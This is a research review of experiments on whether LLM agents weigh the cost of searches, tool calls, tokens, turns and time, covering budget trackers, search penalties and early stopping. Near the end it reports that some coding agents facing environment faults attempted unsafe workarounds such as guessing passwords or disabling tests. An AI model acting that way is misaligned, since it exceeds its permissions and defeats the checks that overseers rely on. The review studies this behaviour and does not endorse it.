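| Reward lost for one unneeded search | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 57.3% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 59.8% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 54.4% |
| 100% | 0.64 | 56.4% |

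A search penalty of 10% of the reward did not change the number of searches. A model that weighed each search would have skipped it on any question it could reliably answer from memory, since searching would have reduced the reward by a tenth for no benefit. Such questions probably existed, because a model trained without a search tool answered 26% of the set correctly. So under the 10% penalty, the model seems to have kept a fixed policy of searching once. With a 50% penalty, it searched about a third less on average.

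The pattern was different on questions that required several facts. On one such set, the model with no charge on searches made three searches every time, the maximum allowed. With the mildest charge, the average fell to 1.14 searches, and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Harsher charges barely lowered the average further, to 1.07 and 1.10.

Searches probably dropped sharply at the smallest penalty and then levelled off because most of the second and third searches were nearly worthless. Training with any penalty tends to remove those searches, leaving few for a higher penalty to remove. The weigher in the earlier example of 100 tasks likewise dropped its worthless checks at the lowest price. Hint-following predicts the same pattern, but these penalties existed only in the training reward, so there was no wording for the model to interpret as a hint.

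The results depended on the model's initial training as well as the size of the penalty for searching. Gul and colleagues first trained the model on 1,000 examples in which the number of searches was random, between zero and two, and unrelated to what the model knew. Without this step, training often produced a model that always searched, never searched, or failed to learn to use the tool well. If a model never tries answering without a search, training can't reward it for the answers it would have gotten right. On the same multi-fact questions, the model trained with the smallest penalty averaged 0.81 searches and 44.8% accuracy without the initial training, compared with 1.14 searches and 55.4% accuracy with it.

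Cutting the reward by 10% for any tool use can leave a model "tool-shy", according to *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026). Because questions differ in how much searching they need, *SAAS* (2026) rejects a uniform penalty and penalises only unnecessary searches.

Gul and colleagues' prepared models learned something about the benefit of searching, since they searched when it was likely to help rather than at a fixed rate. The experimenters tested this by removing the search tool and counting any attempt to search as a sign that the model couldn't answer the question. By this measure, the models identified questions they couldn't answer about as well as models trained directly to do so.

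These results don't rule out a more selective habit, such as searching whenever a question looks unfamiliar. Each model was trained under one set of prices, and the comparison is between separately trained models. The results therefore show that prices used in training can affect what a model learns to do, but not whether the trained model weighs prices when it acts. Testing that would require telling a trained model about a new price.

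### Why a model may heed the price of a hotel but not of a search

Most language models respond to price when choosing what to buy. In Kireyev's hotel experiment, 21 of the 28 models became less likely to choose a room as its price rose. Of the other seven, five nearly always chose the first hotel listed, and two showed no meaningful response to price.

Models differed greatly in how strongly they responded to price. By Kireyev's estimates, doubling a hotel's price cut the odds that GPT-5.4 would choose it by a factor of about 130, but cut the odds for Qwen3 30B-A3B by a factor of only about 1.3. The prompt asked which hotel the model chose, without asking it to save money. Every option had a price, and the choices depended on the amounts, so hint-following is an unlikely explanation, and a fixed habit would not produce this result.

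GPT-5.4 was the most price-sensitive of the models in that experiment, yet it hardly changed its use of deep research when its budget rose. These results are compatible because a larger budget doesn't lower the price of each action. GPT-5.4 also spent less on tools than the other two models in *EcoAgent-Bench*, so it may have given too much weight to the price of its actions. For this model at least, it is too simple to say that models respond to hotel prices but ignore search prices.

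But the two kinds of choice do seem to differ, most likely because a hotel listing shows the benefit next to the price. The model can see the star rating, the reviews and the neighbourhood before it chooses. To decide whether a search is worth 20 points, it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong and how likely the search is to correct it. Qwen3-8B's overconfidence shows that these estimates can be badly wrong.

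The experiments fit this explanation fairly well. Models did well when they could compare one price with another, as on the shorter tasks in *CostBench*, or when the prompt supplied the probabilities, as in the box problem. They did worse when they had to estimate what a search or a test would add. An agent could therefore take cost into account and still have a flat response curve, because it doesn't know how much an extra action would help.

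Showing a model the benefits of its actions is not enough, though. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B played only 20% of the box games optimally, even when it was given every probability. Reasoning also seems to make price matter more in shopping. When Kireyev asked models to reason before choosing a hotel, all five that did so became willing to pay less for a better review score. The amount Phi-4 Mini would pay for one extra point on a ten-point scale fell from $1,020 to $147.

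The setting may also matter. Choosing a hotel is the whole task, and the price is one of a few facts on the page, whereas a search is one step in a task about something else, and the agent may have read its price many turns earlier. Wang and Xu's experiment supports this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to charges when collecting coloured balls but not when writing code.

Training could also contribute. Models have presumably read a great deal about people comparing hotel prices and very little about researchers who pay for each search. Reward training that counts only correct answers then gives them no reason to spend less. Hotel prices are also in dollars, while experiments with agents often use points or invented units, which a model might not treat as real money. None of these experiments varied only the currency.

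An experimenter could separate these explanations by presenting searches like hotels, in a list that gives each search tool's price in dollars and its measured chance of finding the answer. The model would choose one tool or none. It would then face the same choice in the middle of a research task, first with both figures beside each tool and then with only the prices. If it chose well from the list but ignored the same figures during the task, the setting would explain the failure. If it chose well whenever it had both figures but poorly with only the prices, its problem would be estimating the benefit of a search.

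A model that passed this test might still trade off cost and benefit at the wrong rate. At a nightly rate of $250, the models with reliable estimates valued one extra review point at between $68 and $1,071. Studies of human travellers found values between zero and about $61. The gap is large, although those studies measured slightly different things and Kireyev didn't give people the same choices. An agent that valued quality this highly in its own work could respond to every change in the price of a check and still run far more checks than its user would want.

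## Experiments that limit calls, tokens, turns or time

Organisations usually control an agent's spending by stopping the run at a limit, not by charging for each action. An agent can look indifferent to cost because it doesn't know its limit, loses track of its spending or misjudges what the task still needs, even if it would otherwise compare costs and benefits correctly.

### Stating a budget

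Nabi and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether a stated budget changes what an agent does. Their agent repaired short Python programs. On each turn it submitted a complete replacement for the faulty program and learned only how many hidden tests the replacement passed. The main model was Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the study had 5,835 runs in total.

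In the main experiment, the budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. One added sentence gave the agent this total and explained that both input and output counted towards it. The placebo was an unrelated sentence about a batch of tasks. Each condition had 544 runs.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run | Runs stopped by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 | 136 |
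| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 121 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 | 253 |
| Budget enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 214 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 229 |

In the first two conditions, the software stopped runs only at the hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

Enforcing the budget lowered the repair rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. Telling the agent the enforced budget hardly changed how many tokens it used, an average of 609 compared with 602 when it was given an unrelated sentence instead. With a tighter budget of 1,000 tokens, telling the agent the budget lowered the repair rate by 4.2 points (0.2 to 8.1). Smaller tests found no benefit from a countdown on every turn, advice to plan the work, or a warning that going over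 budget would end the attempt.

The unenforced budget is the most informative condition because the agent could ignore it. The agent did ignore it, and used six times the stated amount on average. This was still 8% less than with no budget, but the difference may not reflect restraint. With no budget, about 144 runs failed, and 136 of them continued until they reached the hidden ceiling. With the stated budget, about 128 failed, and 121 of them reached it. The software therefore had to stop about 95% of failing runs in both conditions. The 16 additional successes with the stated budget are enough to explain the lower average.

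Those successes may not have come from the budget either. Nabi and colleagues tested the unrelated sentence only with an enforced budget, where it raised the repair rate more than the budget sentence did.

These results are good evidence that this agent did not adjust its work to a stated number of tokens, but weaker evidence about whether it weighs extra actions. The agent had few extra actions to give up, because a run ended as soon as a program passed, and another attempt after a failed test doesn't count as extra. It could save tokens only by writing less or by declining to submit code. An agent that was still running after 1,532 tokens also had reason to conclude that the budget wasn't enforced. When the budget was enforced, it allowed only about two attempts, so the agent had little room to ration tokens.

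The models were also small by current standards. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, repaired 11.1% of programs without a budget and none with a budget. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models might respond differently. They also suggest repeating the experiment with a limit on turns, because an agent can count turns exactly but can only estimate how many tokens it has used.

### Showing an agent what remains

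In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited tool calls instead of tokens. Their main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and answered 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires persistent web searching. It had separate limits, of the same size, for searches and for opening pages. They also tested a "Budget Tracker", which showed the agent after every result how many calls it had used and had left.

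| Limit for each tool | Tracker | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents | 10.3% |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents | 10.5% |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents | 12.6% |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents | 12.8% |

Without the tracker, the agent made 45% fewer searches under a limit of 10 than under a limit of 100. This drop probably happened because the limit cut the agent off, since an agent that averages 14 searches when it has plenty of calls will often reach 10. The agent probably wasn't choosing to search less, because it seems not to have known its limit. Liu and colleagues describe it as unaware of how many calls remained, and the explanation of the limits was part of the tracker's instructions.

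The results at higher limits fit this explanation. The agent reached a limit of 30 on 9% of questions and never reached a limit of 100, so its average number of searches barely changed when the limit rose from 30 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched more and reached the limit of 30 on 43% of questions. Its average rose from 22.77 searches to 29.93 when the limit rose to 100.

Liu and colleagues interpret the steady counts between 30 and 100 as a rigid strategy that ignores the budget. But if the agent didn't know its limit, the counts don't show whether it was acting out of habit or weighing extra actions.

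At a limit of 10, adding the tracker increased the agent's searches by 8%, nearly doubled the number of pages it opened, and raised its cost per question by 31% and its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The 40.4% saving in searches that Liu and colleagues report comes from comparing the agent with the tracker at a limit of 10 to the plain agent at a limit of 100.

Disclosing a limit can lead an agent to use more calls, because it may treat the limit as an amount to use up. If unused calls have no value, an agent that learns it has six searches left has a good reason to continue. The tracker's messages also encouraged further searching, since each result was followed by an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources.

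The tracker's instructions also prescribed how much to search. The agent was to send three to five queries at once with at least 70% of the budget left, two or three with between 30% and 70% left, and only one below that. Under a limit of 10, an agent could follow these instructions by making four searches, then three, then one, without estimating what a search would add. Its behaviour would adapt to the budget only because it was following instructions. A tracker that displayed the numbers without advice would be a better test.

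The tracker had a different effect in 114 simulated customer-service tasks. With a limit of 10 calls in total, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.38 calls with the tracker and 6.29 without it, and its success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5% when the tracker was added. With a limit of 50, the tracker slightly raised the average number of calls, from 6.59 to 6.82. The agent faced the same limits with and without the tracker, so being cut off doesn't easily explain why it made fewer calls under the limit of 10. This is the study's best evidence of restraint under a known limit, although the instructions had asked for restraint.

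On 500 software issues, with a limit of 50 commands per issue, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 55.4% with the tracker and 36.8% without it, though it used about 46 commands per issue either way. An agent that can see it is nearing the limit may finish its fix and submit it in time.

That could explain why disclosure helped here but not in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, where the software tested every attempt immediately and the agent didn't have to hand anything in before the end. Liu and colleagues had no placebo sentence, so part of their gain could come from adding any text. But their gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the 7.2 points that the unrelated sentence added in the other study.

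Liu and colleagues also built a system designed to use up its allowance of calls. It checks each proposed answer, then either continues or starts again with its remaining calls. With limits of 100, it averaged 87.3 searches per question and cost about $1.10, roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent. Its accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. Many of those searches would look extra in a log, even though the designers intended them.

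### Agents that misjudge what they still need

Lin and colleagues tested budget awareness with internal budgets, which limit the model's own tokens, and external budgets, which limit the money, time or storage space its actions use.

The researchers first let an agent complete a task without a budget and recorded the run. They then replayed the run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget. Asking separately kept the tokens used for forecasting out of the task's token count.

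Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed several searches, software issues and a simulated warehouse. The warehouse agent had to manage cumulative cost, time and storage space over 24 weeks.

The forecasts were poor, even from models that were good at the tasks. Opus 4.7 resolved 71.9% of the software issues, but only 30.3% of its ranges contained the true remaining cost. The highest share for any model on any task was 50.2%, from Gemini on the warehouse task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, ranges that missed the true cost were more often too low than too high.

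In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run through software the first time the model declared its task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it declared the task impossible in 6.6% of its forecasts on runs that went on to succeed, compared with 2.2% for Opus 4.7. The savings were largest on the long warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the short search tasks.

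The agents did not make these savings themselves. They had no budget in the recorded runs, so continuing was not a mistake. The experiment therefore measures an ability that agents need to weigh actions against a limit, but it does not show whether they weigh them.

An agent that weighs extra calls can still appear to ignore a limit if it misjudges how many calls a task needs. Suppose a task needs six calls, and the agent can also make three optional searches before it finishes, each using one call. With a limit of nine, it can do everything. With a limit of six, any search leaves too few calls to finish, so an agent that weighs extra calls and knows the task needs six makes no searches. An agent that weighs them just as carefully but believes the task needs only three calls makes all three searches and runs out before finishing. It makes three searches under both limits, as would an agent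 that searches out of habit.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the agent how many calls the task still needs. The optimist would then stop making optional searches under the limit of six, while the habitual searcher would continue. Charging a fixed price per search also avoids the problem, because the agent knows what one more search costs without having to forecast its later needs.

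Training can improve these forecasts. Lin and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy in predicting whether it would finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. After further reinforcement learning, the model's predicted ranges contained the true value 47% of the time, up from 10.5% before any training. On a different task, trained models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original one, so an agent may forecast well in one kind of work and badly in another.

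### Training agents to fit any budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to adjust to whatever budget they were given. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing Python code. They trained separate agents for limits on tokens, app calls and turns. Each task came with a randomly chosen budget, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget on every turn.

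The untrained models received the same figures but used them poorly. With 36 turns, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only success improved these results, but the resulting agent used about the same amount whatever its budget.

Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of making the reward depend on the budget. One of the simplest gives no reward for a run that exceeds it:

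$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } C \le B \\ 0 & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, $C$ is what it spent, and $B$ is its budget. A harsher version replaces the 0 for overspending with −1, so failing within budget earns more than succeeding slightly over it. Agents trained this way generally stayed within budget more often but completed fewer tasks within it. Averaged across budgets, their success rate was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the milder rule. Lamb and colleagues suggest the harsh penalty may make agents hesitant as they approach the limit. An agent that rarely overspends may therefore be giving up actions it needs.

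Cutting off runs at the budget during training also worked less well, by an average of 7.6 points. Training can discourage the actions that led to overspending when a run may continue past the budget and earn nothing, but a run cut off at the budget contains no such actions.

Agents trained with most of the budget-based rewards used more tokens and turns when their budgets were larger and their tasks harder. Three of these agents also made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns, averaging about 1.9 with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only for success made about one call per turn at every budget. The improvements carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training and, for limits on turns, to a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks.

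This learned response changes with the size of the budget, so it is neither a fixed habit nor a reaction to the mere mention of a budget. The agents may be weighing whether each extra call is worthwhile, or they may have learned a pace for each budget size, such as combining more calls when few turns remain. An agent can follow such a rule without estimating what any particular call will achieve.

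The response to task difficulty doesn't settle whether agents weigh extra actions, because harder tasks need more work and even the agent trained only for success spent more on them. Most of the rewards also gave agents no reason to use less than the full budget. Under the simple rule above, finishing with one turn left earns the same reward as finishing with 20 left.

These agents probably learned to pace themselves according to their budget, which may or may not involve weighing extra actions. Lamb and colleagues changed only the budget and the task. An experimenter could test for weighing by keeping the budget fixed and changing what the actions are worth. For example, the prompt could offer points for each unused turn and state the task's value in points. An agent that weighs extra actions would skip optional checks worth less than the bonus, while one that had only learned a pace would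 probably continue as before.

### Deadlines and elapsed time

There is less evidence on time than on calls and tokens. Most experiments on time set a deadline or ask the agent to work for a given period, and none seems to deduct a stated number of points for each second.

Under a deadline, the time a tool takes should affect how an agent uses it. If tools take much longer than the model's own writing, *Timely Machine* points out, the number of rounds is roughly

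$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{budget}}}{t_{\text{tool}}}$$

An agent with 60 seconds and a search tool that takes 10 seconds can search about six times, so it should plan each search carefully. If the search is almost instant, the agent's reasoning takes most of the time, so it might do better to think less and search more often.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to charging for time. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job contract with a deadline of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. As the prompt explained, each message used up time at 150 words per minute, so a longer message left less time for the rest of the negotiation.

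The agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when every turn also showed the seconds remaining. With a limit of between five and nine messages instead of a deadline, they almost always reached a deal. They could therefore negotiate within a limit, but seem to have been poor at tracking time.

The countdown made agents more willing to accept an offer but hardly made them more concise. The average message shrank from 93 words to 87, and the total word count stayed about the same. An agent that weighed the time each word took would probably have shortened its messages more.

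Other versions of the experiment suggest that wording matters as well as information. Reminders of the original deadline did not consistently help, but phrases that conveyed urgency sometimes worked better than the exact number of seconds. This fits better with agents following hints than with agents calculating what they could still fit in.

Larger experiments with recent models show that a deadline can change an agent's behaviour even when it doesn't force the agent to stop. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so the agent must decide when its work is good enough.

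In one comparison, Cole and colleagues changed only Claude Opus 5.5's time limit. No run reached its limit. With eight hours instead of four, Opus scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 on aircraft design (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges (3.6 to 10.5). Yet with the eight-hour limit, 38 of the 48 aircraft runs and 40 of the 48 storm-surge runs finished within four hours. When they raised the aircraft limit to 16 hours, Opus worked for an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5 and gained another 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3).

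An agent that is sure it won't reach a limit has no reason to economize, so an agent with accurate beliefs would have ignored most of these changes. But on aircraft design, Opus hurried under the four-hour limit, even though it stopped after a median of 1.1 hours. It always used all 12 of the test flights it was allowed, and it made the last one after a median of 51 minutes with the four-hour limit and 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. At the slower pace, it would still have had more than two hours left under the four-hour limit.

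On four other tasks, Opus gave a sensible reason for stopping, which was that too little time remained for another change and a full check. Halving the time limit reduced the unused time to 60% to 67% of what it had been. If Opus stopped only for the reason it gave, the unused time would have been about the same under both limits, and if it used a fixed share of the limit, the unused time would have halved. The result is closer to a fixed share, so Opus may be treating the limit partly as a sign of how much work the user wants.

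Other models responded differently. GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft task for about 1.6 hours whether it had 8 or 16 hours, and its scores were about the same. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all the available time on every task. The tasks had no pass mark and finishing early earned nothing, so working until the deadline was reasonable. It doesn't show that these two models would ignore a penalty for using more time.

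Asking agents to work for longer can lead them to take extra actions. *AgentTime* gave agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work on each. The longest requested time for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. When asked to work 16 times as long, GPT-6 Astra took about 12 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol five times and Claude Fable 5.1 about twice. But on nearly two thirds of tasks, agents scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

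Astra spent some of the added time filling the period. Reviewers could classify what it was doing near the end of 158 runs. In 74 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then put itself to sleep. Some of the rechecking may have been useful, but much of it would probably count as extra if nobody had asked Astra to continue. The instruction to continue explains this behaviour better than habit or a judgement that the checks were worthwhile.

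Fable's weak response seems to conflict with the results of Cole and colleagues, who found that the newer Fable 5.2 consistently used 82% to 88% of its limit. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. When a task has a clear end, Fable mostly stops there, however much time it has been given. On the open-ended tasks in *AgentTime*, Fable 5.1 worked about eight times as long when the requested time was 16 times as long, compared with about 1.6 times as long on the other tasks.

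Agents also misjudge time, but they seem to overestimate it, whereas they underestimate tokens. In *AgentTime*, 83% of Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too high, as were 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable 5.1's. In the agent tasks of *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, models' estimates were 5 to 10 times the actual duration. The studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast with the token forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected is only suggestive.

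If the contrast is real, the same agent could look careless under a token limit because it underestimates how many tokens it needs, uses them freely and runs out. It could also look overcautious under a deadline because it overestimates how long each step takes, skips useful checks and finishes early. Opus's hurry on the aircraft might be partly due to overestimating time in this way. Giving the agent a clock and the measured duration of each step would help test this. An agent that hurried only for fear of running out of time should then slow down.

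## Whether agents drop the unneeded actions or act less overall

If an agent makes 40% fewer calls when calls have a price, it may have dropped only useless calls, or useful ones too. An agent that weighs its actions drops the least valuable ones first, while one told to be frugal may skip calls regardless of their value or stop before it has what it needs, as GPT-5.4 often seemed to do in *EcoAgent-Bench*.

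### A measure of selectivity

Selectivity is the degree to which a cost removes unneeded actions and leaves needed ones in place. A simple measure is the fall in unneeded actions minus the fall in needed ones:

$$S = (u_0 - u_1) - (n_0 - n_1)$$

Here $u$ is the number of actions per task on tasks that don't need them, $n$ is the number on tasks that do, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the cost is imposed.

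In the earlier example of 100 tasks, 40 checks were worthless and 60 had some value. Suppose two agents make every check when checks are free but only 60 when each costs 1 point. The first agent drops the 40 worthless checks, so its selectivity is 1 − 0 = 1. The second drops 40% of each kind, so its selectivity is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The first agent's checks still gain 850 points, while the second's gain only about 510. Selectivity can also be negative, for example if an agent skips the longest checks and those are the useful ones.

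Even a perfect weigher can have a selectivity below 1. At a price of 10 points, it also drops the 30 checks worth only 5 points, half of the useful ones, so its selectivity falls to 0.5. At 50 points, it drops every check and scores 0. Researchers should therefore compare an agent's selectivity with a perfect weigher's at the same price. The comparison is most informative when the price is low enough that most of the useful checks are still worth making.

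### Easy and hard tasks under discouraging prompts

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that can be used to estimate selectivity. It has 18 kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. An easy question might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented organisation that appears only in the tool's database. Code tasks range from printing 2 + 3 to tracing a long recursive program. Without tools, six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones.

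With tools and a neutral prompt, the models made between one and two calls per task on average. Llama-3.3-70B made about two, even on the easy tasks. The experimenters then tried prompts that discouraged tool use. The table shows the average effect on the single-step tasks. I calculated selectivity from the falls in tool use on easy and hard tasks. The last row shows a method that steers the model using its internal activity.

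| Change from the neutral prompt | Fall in calls per easy task | Fall in calls per hard task | Selectivity | Change in accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools only if necessary | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −1.9 points |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −11.1 points |
| Do not use tools | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 | −41.4 points |
| Steering by internal activity | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.8 points |

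Every prompt that discouraged tool calls reduced them at every difficulty level. The prompt that described tools as expensive reduced calls somewhat selectively, but for each call saved per task, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones. An agent calling tools out of fixed habit would not have made fewer calls, but one following the prompt's hint could have. Because the prompt stated no price, even an agent that carefully weighed each call would have had to guess how many useful calls to give up.

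Task difficulty only roughly separates needed calls from unneeded ones, which may make the models look less selective than they were. Qwen3-1.7B solved just 37% of the easy tasks without tools, so it needed many of its calls on them. Llama-3.3-70B cut 0.34 calls per hard task with almost no loss of accuracy, so some of its calls on those tasks were probably unneeded.

Qwen3-14B's results show why the total number of calls isn't enough to tell whether an agent dropped the unneeded ones. With the prompt that called tools expensive, it made 1,020 calls on 2,250 tasks and got 77.3% right. When it also had to reason about whether it needed a tool, it made almost the same number of calls, 1,034, but got 85.5% right, and its selectivity rose from about 0.12 to 0.39. But reasoning didn't help every model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it would use a tool but never produced a valid call, so its calls fell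 to zero for a reason unrelated to cost.

### Information about need that models don't act on

Sun and colleagues tested whether models lack the information to be selective or have it but don't use it. They had each model answer without tools and recorded which tasks it failed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict those failures from the model's internal activity just before it began to reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

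Based on the classifier's output, the researchers began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Asking the model itself whether it needed a tool worked less well. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 90.4% of tasks right when the classifier guided it and 87.1% when its own answer did.

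In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using a stricter definition of need. They counted a model as needing a tool on a problem if it failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B used a calculator on 45% of the arithmetic problems where it didn't need one and 76% of those where it did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 14% and 26%. A general request to economise could therefore help Qwen3-8B but would probably harm Llama-3.1-8B, which already makes too few calls.

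In most of the mismatches, the classifier had correctly identified whether the model needed the call, but the model had acted otherwise, often when the classifier's confidence was high. Cheng and colleagues then used the classifier to force or block calls. For Qwen3-8B, the share of mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions, where need was harder to detect.

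These results are some evidence that the extra calls come from habit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* attributes extra calls to models misjudging what they know, but the models here seem to have fairly good information about whether a call is needed and still don't act on it, which is what a habit would produce.

One reason for caution is that the calls in the neutral condition were free, so an agent that weighed them had no reason to skip one just because it was probably unneeded. It is harder to explain why such an agent would skip a free call that it needed. Llama-3.1-8B left a free calculator unused on 74% of the problems it couldn't reliably solve, so it must have misjudged the calculator's value or not considered it.

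Second, the classifier may have detected long numbers, which make arithmetic hard, rather than what the model believes about its need for a tool. Sun and colleagues trained another classifier only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, with about the same number of calls, accuracy was 82.2% with this classifier and 84.8% with the original. They acknowledge that the original may also rely on surface signs of difficulty.

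Training experiments can't easily settle the question either. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers with few tool calls over answers with many, which cut its tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%. The paper presents this as correcting the model's view of its own knowledge, but the model may only have learned a habit of calling tools less often. The paper's experiment with a deduction per call can't rule this out either.

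Charging for calls would be a better test. If the model then dropped mainly the calls that the classifier marked as unneeded, it would be using information that it had no reason to use when calls were free. If it cut calls equally regardless of the classifier's output, it would just be acting less.

### Work that continues after the tests pass

Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. Yang, Xue and colleagues (*Done, But Still Working*, 2026) measured what this work achieves in about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models on real software issues. They replayed the commands in each run and scored the intermediate versions of the fix with tests the agent never saw. This showed when a fix first became correct, whether the agent later broke it, and how much each stage cost.

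The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two agent programs. In the simpler one, mini-SWE-agent, its own tests passed in 60% of runs. In those runs, it then ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost, and 80% to 87% of the time it submitted the fix it already had. In SWE-agent, which includes a review step before submission, 66% of the cost came after its tests first passed.

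Yang and colleagues tried several ways to make the agent stop earlier in mini-SWE-agent:

- **Telling it.** The standard prompt asks the agent to test edge cases before it finishes. Replacing this with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests pass saved only 8.4%, so the prompt explains little of the additional work.
- **Asking it.** At the first pass, they asked the agent whether it would submit now. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases and mostly ignored the question, issuing its next command instead. The saving was under 1%.
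- **Asking a separate copy.** A fresh copy of the model, which saw only the issue, the fix and the test result, saved 14.0% by deciding when to stop. The share of issues resolved fell by 0.5 points.
- **Imposing a rule.** Software that ended the run once the tests had passed twice on the same fix saved 22.8% and resolved 1.0 point fewer issues. The study could not rule out a loss of more than two points.
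- **Training it.** They fine-tuned the agent on its own runs, cut short where the rule would have stopped them. Over six repetitions of the training, it saved an average of 30.0% and resolved 1.2 points fewer issues.

The fine-tuned agent was selective about when to stop, but it seems to have learned the rule rather than how to weigh whether to run another test. When it was given the original agent's runs, the fix it submitted differed from the rule's in at most 2.2% of them. An agent trained on random stopping points gave up early and resolved only 2.2% of issues.

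### Carrying on after a block

A failing agent may continue because it is too optimistic, like the models in *BAGEN* that recognised failure late. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents with stronger evidence that they could not proceed. They took 102 solvable coding tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as making the source folder read-only. For each lasting fault, they defined what an agent would have to see to know that it needed outside help. For the read-only folder, this was a refused edit plus either proof that the administrator owned the folder or a refused attempt to change its permissions.

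Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. When a fault required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls, and about a third of runs continued to the limit. The agents could have ended the run by reporting that they hadn't verified a fix. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol never reached the limit in these runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it in 90.4% and Kimi K2.5 in 87.1%.

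Some of the persistence looks like habit. After one fault cut off access to the environment, 79.3% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. Repeating a call makes sense when a fault might be temporary, but much less sense after dozens of failures.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and instructions on when to use it. Calls made after there was sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Attempts at unsafe workarounds, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%.

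Their design also included temporary faults, which cleared after one or two failed calls, so agents needed to keep trying. On these faults, the share of runs that reached the limit hardly changed, so the tool mostly reduced useless calls. But in ten runs, nine of them by Terra, the agent handed over a problem that would have cleared, and Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

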